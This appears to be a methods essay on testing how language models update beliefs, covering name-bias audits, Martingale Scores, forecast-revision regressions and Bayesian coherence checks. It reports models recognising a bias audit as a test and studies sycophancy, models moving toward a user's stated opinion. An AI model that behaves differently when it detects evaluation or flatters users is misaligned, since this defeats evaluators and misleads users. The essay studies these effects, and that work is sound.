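*A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports an early set of matched-pair tests based on a well-known puzzle about Linda, an outspoken woman with a history of activism. People tend to think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Jiang and colleagues gave nine models 500 problems of this type, each with one solved example that featured Linda in one version and a man called Bob in the other.

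McNemar's test compares the two versions using only the problems that a model gets right in one version and wrong in the other. When answering directly, GPT-4 Turbo solved 110 problems only with the Linda example and 13 only with the Bob example. If the change had no effect, those 123 problems should split about evenly. The test statistic is (110 − 13)/√123 = 8.7, and a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Changing Linda to Bob significantly reduced accuracy in 16 of 18 combinations of model and prompting method.

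Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models relied on superficial patterns instead of reasoning. But Linda's name appears in many discussions of this fallacy, so it may have helped the models recall the rule. In that case, the failures with Bob were at least partly recall failures. In another test, Jiang and colleagues replaced celebrities' names with ordinary ones in 100 problems. They write that they rejected every hypothesis of no effect, but only 19 of the 54 results in their table are significant. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

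More recent studies have applied the same method to hiring. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except for the name. GPT-3.5 Turbo invited only the applicant with a typically White name in 953 pairs and only the one with a typically Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in invitation rates. Among models released since 2024, none significantly favoured White names, and the largest gap was 3.01 points in favour of Black names.

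*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons between names was significant after correction for the number of tests. List order had a clearer effect than names did. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking, about twice the largest effect of a name, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

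Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to the triage rankings to find out how small an effect they could detect. They estimated a gap of 0.50 places as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08. The second estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so they could have missed a real effect of that size.

### When the model has a reason to use the feature

Random assignment makes a name irrelevant within an experiment, but the model has no information about the assignment. Outside the experiment, names are correlated with age, nationality and income, and a model may have learned such a correlation, or a false one, from its training text. In that case, a nonzero slope reflects a mistaken assumption about the feature, and the model may have reasoned correctly from that assumption. *BiasCause* (2025) describes models that infer a person's social group from a name and then draw a false conclusion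 from the group. Judging by the reasoning the models wrote, this pattern accounted for 46.4% to 62.5% of the wrong answers to one set of questions. This explanation is less plausible for placeholder Latin, because it is hard to think of an outcome that such text would predict.

One test is to tell the model that the feature is random. If the feature then stops influencing the model's answers, the influence probably came from an assumption about what the feature means. If the influence persists, faulty updating is more likely. However, a model would also keep using the feature if it doubted the statement, as Model D doubted the report's stated reliability.

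Telling a model that the names are random can have side effects. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) asked large models to forecast series of numbers and found that detailed information about how the series arose could be counterproductive. The statement about names could also reveal the purpose of the experiment. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that differed only in the name, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. If names stop influencing a model after it is told they are random, the reason may therefore be only that it recognised a test. Putting the two versions in separate conversations makes recognition less likely, and comparing the statement with another notice of similar length would show whether the mention of randomness matters.

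### Omitted variables and remembered outcomes

Without random assignment, an apparently irrelevant feature may be correlated with a relevant one. Vohra and Ravikiran found this when they repeated part of their hiring test with reworded instructions. In that part, the Black names happened to be on weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the others. As a result, the new wording seemed to lower the ratings of Black-named applicants by 0.32 points relative to White-named ones. When they compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect shrank to 0.01.

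Experimenters can avoid this by randomising names, but they can't randomise whether a company really announced a new product. An omitted variable doesn't excuse errors that follow a relevant fact the model knew. If large companies make more announcements, a model that sees a company's size but not its announcements should use size to estimate them, and its errors should still average zero at every size. However, the omitted variable can mislead the tester about the remedy. If errors rise or fall with company size, the model might seem to have a wrong belief about size when it actually doesn't know how size relates to announcements.

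Regressions that use outcomes can also mislead if the model saw those outcomes in training. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, argue that a test of prediction is valid only if the test data and the training data do not overlap. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, estimated how likely a model was to have memorised the outcome for a given company and date. Its forecasts of share returns and investment were more predictive where memorisation was more likely, and this pattern was no longer statistically significant after the training cutoff. A model that has memorised the outcome makes small errors whether or not it can use the evidence. Its answers may also barely change when an irrelevant feature changes, so memorisation can hide a fault even in a randomised test that uses no outcomes.

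### Testing many covariates

A tester who tries enough irrelevant features will find one that seems to matter. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) compared every pair of ten name groups, making 45 comparisons per condition. If names had no effect, about two of the 45 would still be significant at the 5% level. In one example from the paper, the model Nemotron gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. A gap picked from many comparisons is likely to overstate the true difference.

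The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For the 14 models that Gao and colleagues tested on race, it lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0036, so the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast are no longer significant. Vohra and Ravikiran used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of positive findings that are false. Either correction makes real effects harder to detect. With a Bonferroni correction for 36 features, the earlier example needs about 260 matched pairs instead of 125.

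Multicalibration applies the zero-error condition to a whole class of covariates at once, by requiring calibration within every group in a chosen collection:

E[Y − p | the case is in group g, and p is in band I] ≈ 0 for every g and I,

where a band is a range of predictions, such as 0.6 to 0.7. A model could pass an ordinary calibration test by being overconfident about long answers and underconfident about short ones, but it would fail this condition if the collection included groups for length.

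*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies the idea to language models that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. It groups comparisons by the order of the answers, their relative length, and whether either came from the judge's own family of models. The judge can see the order, which should be irrelevant, and the length, which may affect what people prefer. It doesn't see which model wrote an answer, though it might recognise the style.

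The method uses human choices to learn where the judge's probabilities are wrong, then adjusts them. Across five datasets, the median reduction in group error was about 64% for order, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. The correction worked without labels for these groups because it could use numerical summaries of the answers' text, but adding the labels reduced the errors further.

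The paper notes that its method does not identify whether a feature caused the judge's error. The same limit applies to Models A, B and C. If the groups included "favourable report" and "unfavourable report", the correction would change all three models' predictions to 0.80 and 0.20. It would supply the fact Model A lacked, enlarge Model B's update and offset Model C's false belief. Because the corrected predictions would be the same, they would not show which of these repairs each model needed.

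## Testing whether changes of belief can be predicted in advance

Suppose a model gives a probability, then reads or reasons further and gives another. It certainly had its first answer available when it gave the second. If the first answer predicts which way the second will move, the model could have made part of that change straight away. Tests based on this idea compare successive estimates, so a tester doesn't need to know what the model read in between, and two of the three tests below don't require knowing the outcome either.

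### The martingale property

Suppose a Bayesian gives an event a 20% chance and is about to read a report that is right 80% of the time. A favourable report would raise the odds from 1 to 4 to even, a probability of 0.50. An unfavourable one would lower them to 1 to 16, or about 0.06. The chance of a favourable report is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, which leaves 0.68 for an unfavourable one. The average posterior is

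0.32 × 0.50 + 0.68 × 0.059 = 0.20,

the same as the prior, because a large but unlikely rise balances a small but likely fall. This is the martingale property: a Bayesian's expected posterior, by its own lights, equals its prior. In symbols,

E[posterior − prior | prior = p] = 0 for every p.

Beliefs can still change a lot, but the average change should be zero. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance today and expects to give it 30% on average tomorrow should already give it 30%.

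Models A, B and C all pass this test when they start from 0.5. Each ends at 0.67 or 0.33 equally often, which averages 0.50, so the test doesn't detect Model B's faulty updating. The models differ when they start from other priors. From a prior of 0.2, Model B moves half the correct distance in log odds, to 0.33 or 0.11, and its average posterior is 0.32 × 0.33 + 0.68 × 0.11 = 0.18. Its belief therefore falls by about two percentage points on average, and from a prior of 0.8 it rises by the same amount.

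Model C applies Bayes' rule perfectly, yet it gives the same answers as Model B and shows the same drift. Because it assumes the report is right only two thirds of the time, it assigns a 40% probability to a favourable report, when the actual rate is 32%. Its average posterior is exactly 0.20 under its own probabilities, but drifts when the tester averages over the reports that actually arrive. Model A, which uses the correct error rate for its garbled copy, shows no drift from any prior. A test of the martingale property therefore doesn't misclassify Model A's missing information as faulty updating, but it can't separate Model B's faulty updating from Model C's mistaken assumption.

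### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a regression:

posterior − prior = β₀ + β₁ × prior + scatter.

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low beliefs tend to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative score means that beliefs tend to move towards the middle. Models B and C would each score about 0.06 if half of their priors were 0.2 and half were 0.8.

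A model can score zero and still update badly. A model that ignores all evidence scores zero because its belief never changes. A model that adds ten points to every estimate also scores zero, because the intercept, β₀, captures all of the drift.

He and colleagues tested six models, which are now several generations old: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two models from DeepSeek (R1 and V3) and two versions of Llama 4 (Scout and Maverick). The models worked on three kinds of problem:

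- forecasting questions from Metaculus and the betting site Polymarket;
- contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their views and invite counterarguments;
- decisions on whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

The models either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of themselves. In some runs, the prompt included an instruction to argue only for their existing belief, in others an instruction to consider that they might be wrong, and in the rest neither.

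GPT-4o, acting as a judge, estimated the probability of a "yes" from the models' reasoning, before the first step and after every later one. The models didn't state probabilities themselves, so the scores describe how the judge's estimates changed per step of reasoning.

With chain of thought, the score was positive in 51 of 54 settings. The average was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. For paper review, He and colleagues report an average of 0.086, but their individual scores produce that figure only if the negative ones are counted as positive. With the minus signs kept, the average is 0.057.

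A score of 0.037 is small for a single step. It means that the expected change in a belief of 0.8 is about two percentage points higher than the expected change in a belief of 0.2. But if the same slope applied at each of ten steps, the expected gap between two beliefs would grow by 44%, since 1.037¹⁰ is about 1.44.

Debate gave less consistent results. In forecasting, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative, and none of the 18 differed significantly from zero. In paper review, all 18 were positive, and the largest was 0.25.

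The instruction to argue only for the existing belief should raise the score, so it can be used to check the method. In forecasting with chain of thought, it raised the average from 0.031 without an instruction to 0.062, while the advice to consider being wrong lowered the average to 0.018. But in paper review, the instruction to argue for the existing belief lowered the average from 0.086 to about zero, and all three negative chain-of-thought scores come from paper review with this instruction. The score seems to measure something close to entrenchment in forecasting, but the paper-review results are harder to interpret.

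He and colleagues also compared Martingale Scores with accuracy. The Brier score tended to be worse in settings where the Martingale Score was further from zero. Answering 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25. For forecasting with chain of thought, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below that, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one above it. They acknowledge that they did not demonstrate this link in paper review, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as the correct answer. ChangeMyView has no correct answers, so the evidence linking high Martingale Scores to poor judgement comes from forecasting, where the scores were lowest.

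The judge, GPT-4o, is another source of doubt. Its estimates correlated at between 0.72 and 0.88 with those of three other models and two people, according to He et al. The scores are therefore unlikely to depend on the quirks of one judge, but the judges could still share an error. He et al. told the judge to base each estimate only on the steps up to that point, yet showed it the whole chain of reasoning at once. If its early estimates already included part of a later change in belief, the score would be too high. Suppose that true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 before a step, that the step changes them unpredictably with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the judge's estimate of the earlier belief already includes 30% of the change. Perfect updating would then score about 0.05, which is more than the average for forecasting. Showing the judge one step at a time would prevent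 this.

### Underconfident priors and noisy measurements

A model that updates perfectly can also get a high score if its initial beliefs are too cautious. Suppose it gives 60% to half of a set of events and 40% to the other half, when 80% of the first half and 20% of the second half actually happen. It then learns every outcome and moves to 1 or 0. In the first half its belief rises by an average of 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, and in the second half it falls by an average of 0.20. The priors differ by 0.20 and the average changes differ by 0.40, so the Martingale Score is 0.40 / 0.20 = 2, about eight times the highest score in the study.

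The martingale property still holds under this model's own beliefs. If 60% of the first group had happened, as its priors implied, the average change would have been zero. The fault is in the priors, which may come from a mistaken assumption about how often such events occur. Overconfident priors have the opposite effect. If the model had given 90% and 10% to groups in which 70% and 30% of the events happen, the score would be −0.5, which could hide real entrenchment.

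If outcomes are available, a tester can first check whether the priors are calibrated. In the example, regressing the outcome minus the prior on the prior also gives a slope of 2, so the priors account for the whole effect. But a tester who relies on this check loses one of the method's main advantages, which is that it works without outcomes.

The evidence is mixed on whether underconfident priors explain the results of He and colleagues. In forecasting, the settings with high scores tended to have Brier scores above 0.25, so much of the confidence in those settings was unjustified. But He and colleagues also found a slight overall tendency for beliefs to move towards the correct answer, which would happen if some early estimates had been too cautious.

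Noise in the measured prior pushes the score down. If a measurement is too high by chance, the prior looks higher than it was and the change looks smaller, so the two are negatively related even when updating is perfect. With independent noise in the prior, the score for a perfect updater is

−(variance of noise) / (variance of true priors + variance of noise).

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, against a spread of 0.2 in the true priors, gives a slope of −0.0025/(0.04 + 0.0025), or about −0.06. Many of the scores in the study are no larger than this. The same noise would make a true slope of 0.10 appear as about 0.04.

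This effect comes from noise that varies from one measurement to the next. A judge who is five points too high on a question at every step doesn't cause it, because the excess cancels out when the change is calculated. Averaging several measurements of the prior reduces the noise. Another remedy is to measure the prior twice, calculate the change from one measurement and use the other as the covariate. The noise in the first measurement is then unrelated to the covariate, so a perfect updater's score is zero on average.

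### Comparing one forecaster with a group

The second test was designed for forecasts of quantities, such as next year's inflation rate. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, regressed forecast errors on forecast revisions:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast) + scatter.

If b is positive, outcomes tend to be higher than forecasts after upward revisions and lower after downward ones, so the revisions were too small. If b is negative, the revisions were too large. But b can be positive for a group's average forecast even when every member updates perfectly.

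To see why, suppose all forecasters start from the same forecast, F, of a quantity x. Each then receives a private signal equal to x plus some independent noise, nᵢ, and moves a fraction K of the way from F to the signal. K is between 0 and 1, and the best value is lower when signals are noisier. For forecaster i,

revision = K(x − F) + K nᵢ

error = (1 − K)(x − F) − K nᵢ.

In the average of a large group, the noise cancels out. The average revision is K(x − F) and the average error is (1 − K)(x − F), so the slope for the group is

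b = (1 − K)/K.

With K = 0.5, the group slope is 1. For example, if the old forecast was 2% and inflation turns out to be 4%, the average forecast rises to 3%, so the revision and the remaining error are both one percentage point.

For an individual, the noise doesn't cancel out. It raises the revision and lowers the error, which creates a negative relationship between them. The part due to x − F creates a positive one. The covariance of revision and error is

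K[(1 − K) × variance of (x − F) − K × variance of noise].

A rational forecaster sets K to the variance of (x − F) divided by the sum of the two variances. This makes the terms in brackets equal, so the individual slope is zero. The forecaster has fully used its own signal, but the group's average forecast gives too little weight to the members' combined information.

Comparing the individual and group slopes separates scattered information from faulty updating. Suppose many copies of Model A each read a different garbled version of the same report. Each copy has a slope of zero. But when the true report is favourable, their average forecast rises only from 0.50 to 0.59, while the event happens 80% of the time, so the group slope is 0.21/0.09, or about 2.2. If many copies of Model B read the true report, the slope is 0.8 both for each copy and for the group. The same is true of Model C, so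 this test can't separate Models B and C either.

The derivation assumes that the forecasters' noise is independent, which is doubtful for copies of one language model or models with similar training. If half of the noise variance in the K = 0.5 example were shared by all forecasters, the group slope would fall from 1 to 1/3. If all of it were shared, the group slope would be 0, the same as the individual slope.

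For average forecasts of US inflation from 1969 to 2010, Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a slope of 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. This implies a K of 1/(1 + 1.23), or about 0.45. They point out that the slope could also arise if most forecasters left their information unchanged for some time and then caught up fully. In that case, forecasters would update every six to seven months on average.

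They also discuss a less flattering explanation, in which forecasters know the right number but change their published forecasts slowly to keep their story consistent. This also gives a positive group slope. Unlike scattered information, it gives a positive slope for each individual too, so we need individual forecasts to tell the two explanations apart.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for 22 series of professional forecasts, including growth, unemployment and interest rates, in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*. The group slope was positive in 17 series, while the slope from pooled individual forecasts was negative in 14. For growth in nominal GDP, the group slope was 0.56 and the individual slope was −0.22. Bordalo and colleagues conclude that forecasters usually overreact to their own information but can't react to information that only others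 have, so the group underreacts. Forecasts of unemployment and short-term interest rates were exceptions, with positive slopes at both levels.

Random noise can also make an individual slope negative, because noise that raises a new forecast raises the measured revision and lowers the error by the same amount. To avoid this, Bordalo and colleagues related the error for one forecast period to the revision for another, and still found overreaction. Lasting differences between forecasters make the pooled slope too positive. A habitual optimist's forecasts are usually too high and tend to come down as news arrives, so negative errors accompany negative revisions. Running a separate regression for each forecaster removes this effect but leaves few observations in each.

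Other explanations don't require forecasters to overweight news deliberately or by habit. Sung (2021) argues in *Macroeconomic Expectations and Cognitive Noise* that random errors in processing new information and in remembering old information can together produce both individual overreaction and group underreaction.

A mistaken assumption can also produce both underreaction and overreaction. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar, 2022) studied 63,601 forecasts of company sales growth and found that revisions were too small after ordinary news and too large after extreme news. The paper suggests that forecasters assume a straight-line relationship between this year's growth and next year's, when extreme growth is in fact more likely to come from a temporary shock and fade. Forecasters who fit one line to all the data will then overreact to extreme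 growth and underreact to ordinary growth, because the line's slope is a compromise between the two. A test that fits a single regression slope to all the forecasts averages these two errors and can hide both.

### The regression applied to language models

*Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (Bybee, 2023), an early study that combined this regression with a language model, measured something slightly different. Bybee gave GPT-3.5 *Wall Street Journal* headlines from 1984 to 2021 and asked whether each would raise or lower quantities such as consumer prices and employment. He subtracted the share of "decrease" answers from the share of "increase" answers to get an expectation for each quarter, then regressed the errors of human professional forecasters on these expectations. The pooled estimate was 0.14 (t = 2.39), which he read as the same underreaction that economists had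 found in average human forecasts.

The human forecasters made the errors, so this result is evidence about their updating, not GPT-3.5's. It suggests that the average human forecast did not fully reflect the information in the headlines. GPT-3.5 was also trained on text from most of the period, which may have included how the economy turned out. Bybee found that the model's expectations followed the human forecasters' revisions much more closely than they followed the actual outcomes, which is evidence against simple recall.

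More recent work applies the regression to a model's errors and revisions. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) reports negative slopes, a sign of overreaction, for forecasts of number series at all six levels of persistence tested. However, *Behavioral Economics of AI* found that large models' short-range forecasts of such series were largely rational, while their longer-range forecasts were biased. Scatter in a model's answers would make the slope more negative, as it does for people, so averaging repeated forecasts is important here too.

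To compare individual and group slopes, a tester needs forecasters with different information. The tester could give each copy of a model a different article about the same event, or let several agents search separately. Asking one model the same question 20 times wouldn't work, because every answer starts from the same prompt and training. If the slope is positive for the average forecast but near zero for each forecaster, that would suggest that the forecasters should share their information. Positive slopes at both levels would suggest that they also misuse the information they already have.

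### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test for a whole sequence of beliefs. It compares how much a forecaster's belief moves with how much more certain the forecaster becomes. For beliefs π₀, π₁, …, π_T,

movement = (π₁ − π₀)² + (π₂ − π₁)² + … + (π_T − π_{T−1})²

uncertainty reduction = π₀(1 − π₀) − π_T(1 − π_T).

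The uncertainty in a belief π, measured as π(1 − π), is largest, at 0.25, when π is 0.5, and falls to zero at certainty. For a Bayesian with a correct model of the evidence, the expected movement in belief equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

This follows from the martingale property. For a single step from π₀ to π₁, expanding the squares gives

movement − reduction = (2π₀ − 1)(π₀ − π₁).

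The first factor is fixed before the evidence arrives, and the second averages zero for a Bayesian, so their product averages zero, as does its sum over any number of steps. Beliefs tend to return towards 0.5 if movement is higher than reduction on average, and to move away from 0.5 if it is lower. A step from exactly 0.5 contributes nothing to the sum, so this test would also miss Model B's first update.

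Suppose a belief moves from 0.5 to 0.8, back to 0.5, and then to 0.8 again. Each step adds 0.09 to movement, for a total of 0.27, but uncertainty falls only from 0.25 to 0.16, a reduction of 0.09. The excess of 0.18 comes entirely from the middle step, when the belief returns to 0.5.

One such path isn't evidence of faulty updating, because a Bayesian would follow it after receiving a favourable report, an unfavourable one and another favourable one, each 80% reliable. With three such independent reports and a prior of 0.5, about 32% of a Bayesian's paths have this movement and reduction. In another 52%, all three reports agree, so movement is only 0.11 and reduction is 0.23. The remaining 16% have a movement of 0.13 and a reduction of 0.09. Over all the paths, both quantities average 0.165. If a model's paths alternated much more often than this, its average movement would exceed its average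 reduction.

Augenblick and Rabin use the test to examine four biases, in which a forecaster gives too much or too little weight to either the evidence or the prior. In one of their examples, the prior is 0.2 and the signal is right 80% of the time. The table applies each bias to that example by halving or doubling a weight in log odds. For the last column, half of the priors are 0.2 and half are 0.8.

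| Updating rule | Posterior after a favourable or unfavourable report | Expected movement | Expected reduction | Martingale Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.50 or 0.06 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0 |
| Half weight on evidence (Model B) | 0.33 or 0.11 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.06 |
| Double weight on evidence | 0.80 or 0.02 | 0.138 | 0.098 | −0.22 |
| Half weight on prior | 0.67 or 0.11 | 0.075 | 0.022 | −0.30 |
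| Double weight on prior | 0.20 or 0.02 | 0.023 | 0.098 | 0.42 |

Too much movement can come from overweighting the evidence or from neglecting the prior, and the Martingale Score is negative in both cases. A tester can tell the two apart by comparing movement and reduction with a Bayesian's values. Doubling the weight on the evidence makes both quantities too large, while halving the weight on the prior makes movement too large and reduction too small. But calculating a Bayesian's values requires knowing what the evidence was and how strong, and a tester who knows that can usually check the posteriors directly.

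The movement test can detect a fault that a calibration check would miss. Imagine a forecaster that reads one 80% reliable report after another and remembers only the latest. Its belief is always 0.8 or 0.2, and events it rates at 0.8 happen 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. But when its belief is 0.8, the next report has a 0.68 chance of being favourable, so its expected next belief is 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.61. Its belief keeps moving, but it never becomes more certain. A language model that loses track of earlier documents in a long prompt could behave the same way.

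The test does not detect a forecaster that misses some reports or ignores them completely, because the forecaster still satisfies the equality if it updates correctly on the rest. Augenblick and Rabin see this as an advantage in some settings, since a rational person can fail to see a piece of news. It is a weakness when the evidence was plainly in the prompt.

To apply the test, a researcher collects many steps, averages movement minus reduction, and checks whether the average differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The ratio of average movement to average reduction gives the size of the effect and should be about 1. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 across the data, because many tiny steps can make the usual significance test unreliable. Paths that start at 0.5 and end in certainty have an expected movement of 0.25 each, so reaching 3 takes at least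 about 12 of them.

Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more belief movement than uncertainty reduction in forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people. People whose forecasts moved too much on one event tended to move too much on others. An algorithm's estimates of the chance of winning during baseball games moved slightly too little. In a large sports betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal once Augenblick and Rabin had removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

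Noise raises measured movement. In a simulation with 20 reports, Augenblick and Rabin added enough measurement noise to spread 95% of answers over a range of 20 percentage points when the true belief was 0.5. This noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 as in the Martingale Score example, raised the ratio from 1 to 1.08. To explain the human forecasters' 20% excess, the range would have to be nearly 50 points, which seems too wide for simple reporting error. Noise of that size could reflect real instability in a person's beliefs, which Augenblick and Rabin would count as a departure from Bayesian updating. With a language model, a tester can check for noise by repeating the question at every step and averaging the answers. If the excess disappears, it came from scatter between answers rather than a consistent tendency to overreact.

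## Checking stated probabilities against Bayes' rule

Models B and C always give the same forecasts, but a tester can tell them apart by also asking what they think of the evidence. The tester puts four questions to each model, each in a new conversation:

1. How probable is the event?
2. If the event is going to happen, how probable is a favourable report?
3. If it isn't going to happen, how probable is a favourable report?
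4. Given a favourable report, how probable is the event?

The answers are the model's prior, its two likelihoods and its posterior. With X for the event and E for the evidence, the first three answers imply a posterior:

implied posterior = P(E|X) P(X) / [P(E|X) P(X) + P(E|not X) (1 − P(X))].

If the model's stated posterior differs from the one implied by Bayes' rule, its answers are incoherent. The calculation doesn't require known outcomes, so it works for events far in the future and for moral questions with no agreed answer.

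| | Prior | Likelihoods of what it read | Implied posterior | Stated posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Model C | 0.50 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Only Model B fails the check. Model C's answer is 13 points too low, but it passes because the calculation starts from its false belief about the report. Model A passes because its likelihoods correctly describe the garbled copy. The check separates faulty updating from mistaken assumptions and missing information, but a model that passes it can still be badly wrong.

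The wording of the likelihood questions can change the test result. Model D, which treats the 80% figure as doubtful, passes if a tester asks for its own probability of a favourable report but looks incoherent if the tester asks what reliability the prompt states.

### One conversation or several

If a model's earlier answers are in its context, it can make the next one fit them. Model B might calculate 0.80 from its earlier answers of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.20, which would hide the fault it shows in ordinary use.

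*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) measured how much this matters for questions about future events. It tested three rules: equivalent descriptions of an event should get the same probability, the probabilities of all outcomes should add up to 100%, and an event should be at least as probable as any narrower event it includes. When each question had its own conversation, almost every pairing of the three models with the three rules had violations in more than half of the scenarios. When all the questions came in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

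Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but don't carry the same beliefs from one conversation to the next. Some of the incoherence may also be random scatter, which averaging repeated answers would reduce.

Within one conversation, the order of the questions can also change the result. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) uses a scenario in which a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimates who is the doctor, then learns that one of them recently performed surgery. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave its likelihoods first, its posterior was exactly 100% in all 210 sessions. When it gave them last, the median posterior was 95%. Asking for the likelihoods first therefore changed the posterior being checked. The order also affected people's answers, but less strongly.

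### Correlation and slope

Because all four answers contain scatter, testers need many comparisons. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, summarise them in a Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC). For two rival hypotheses, H₁ and H₂,

expected update = log [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)]

observed update = log [P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E)] − log [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

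BCC = the correlation between expected and observed updates.

Under Bayes' rule, the two updates are equal.

Imran and colleagues used the probability that a model assigns to a piece of text as the continuation of a prompt, rather than asking the model to state a probability. In one example, the hypotheses are that a speaker's favourite author is William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". The priors are the probabilities of the two names after "My favourite author is", and the posteriors are the same probabilities when the prompt also mentions social observers. The likelihoods are the probabilities of "social observers" after each name.

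GPT-4o wrote material of this kind in ten categories, which gave 6,460 comparisons per model. The models came from five families and had up to 14.8 billion parameters. All were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants.

The coefficients ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model, and generally rose with model size. The slope of observed updates on expected updates ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, whereas Bayes' rule requires a slope of 1.

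A correlation can't detect this shortfall. Model B always moves half the correct distance in log odds, so on a graph of observed against expected updates, its points lie exactly on a line with a slope of 0.5. Its BCC is 1, the same as for a perfect updater, and it would still be 1 if Model B moved only a hundredth of the correct distance.

Imran and colleagues also considered averaging the squared differences between the two updates, but a model that assigns the same probability to every possible word would get a perfect score, because its expected and observed updates are both zero. Reporting the slope alongside the correlation avoids both this problem and the earlier one.

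The low slopes don't establish how much the models under-updated. Errors in the measured likelihoods spread out the expected updates and flatten the slope, even for a perfect updater. If all the scatter came from such errors, and they were independent of everything else, the true slope would be the measured slope divided by the square of the correlation. For the largest Qwen model, that is 0.482/0.743², or 0.87, so its true slope could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.87. Some such error is likely, because the probability of a sentence depends on its wording as well as its meaning. Imran and colleagues found lower slopes for less probable evidence.

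They also acknowledge that the probabilities a model assigns to text may not be beliefs of the kind that guide action. For example, the probability of "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is" may mostly measure how often people write those words. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the coefficient to beliefs that models stated during games and to beliefs inferred from their internal signals, and found that both became less coherent over long interactions.

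### When the evidence is someone's opinion

Atwell and colleagues' BASIL framework uses the elicited-posterior check to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. A model that moves towards the user's opinion isn't necessarily being sycophantic, because the opinion may be evidence. Atwell and colleagues therefore compared three conditions:

- In the neutral condition, the prompt contains evidence about an outcome but no opinion.
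- In the third-party condition, it adds that a named person believes the outcome will occur.
- In the user condition, "I" replaces the person's name.

The descriptive measure is the change in the log odds of the stated posterior from one condition to another. The normative measure is the change in Bayesian error, the root mean squared gap between the stated and implied posteriors.

The models in the main results were Mistral 7B, Phi-4, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small versions of Llama 3.2. They predicted how conversations would end, judged whether actions were moral, and judged whether behaviour would be socially acceptable in a given country. Another language model wrote the evidence for the first two tasks, and the country was the evidence for the third.

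Even with no opinion in the prompt, the Bayesian error ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B. Adding the user's opinion raised the log odds by 0.15 (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 1.16 (the smallest Llama). Those shifts would move an answer of 50% to 54% and 76%, respectively.

The third-party condition shows how much of each shift depended on the opinion being the user's. GPT-4o mini's log odds rose by 0.40 when the opinion was the user's and by 0.32 when it was a third party's. The larger Llama's log odds rose by 0.55 for the user's opinion and fell slightly for a third party's. All six models moved significantly further towards the outcome when the opinion was the user's.

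This extra movement isn't necessarily flattery. Users often know more about their own situation than a stranger does, so a model might have a reason to give their opinions more weight. To test this, Atwell and colleagues would need to ask how probable each opinion is if the outcome occurs and if it doesn't. The normative measure can also count a justified response to the opinion as an error, because it uses the same implied posterior in all three conditions, calculated without the opinion.

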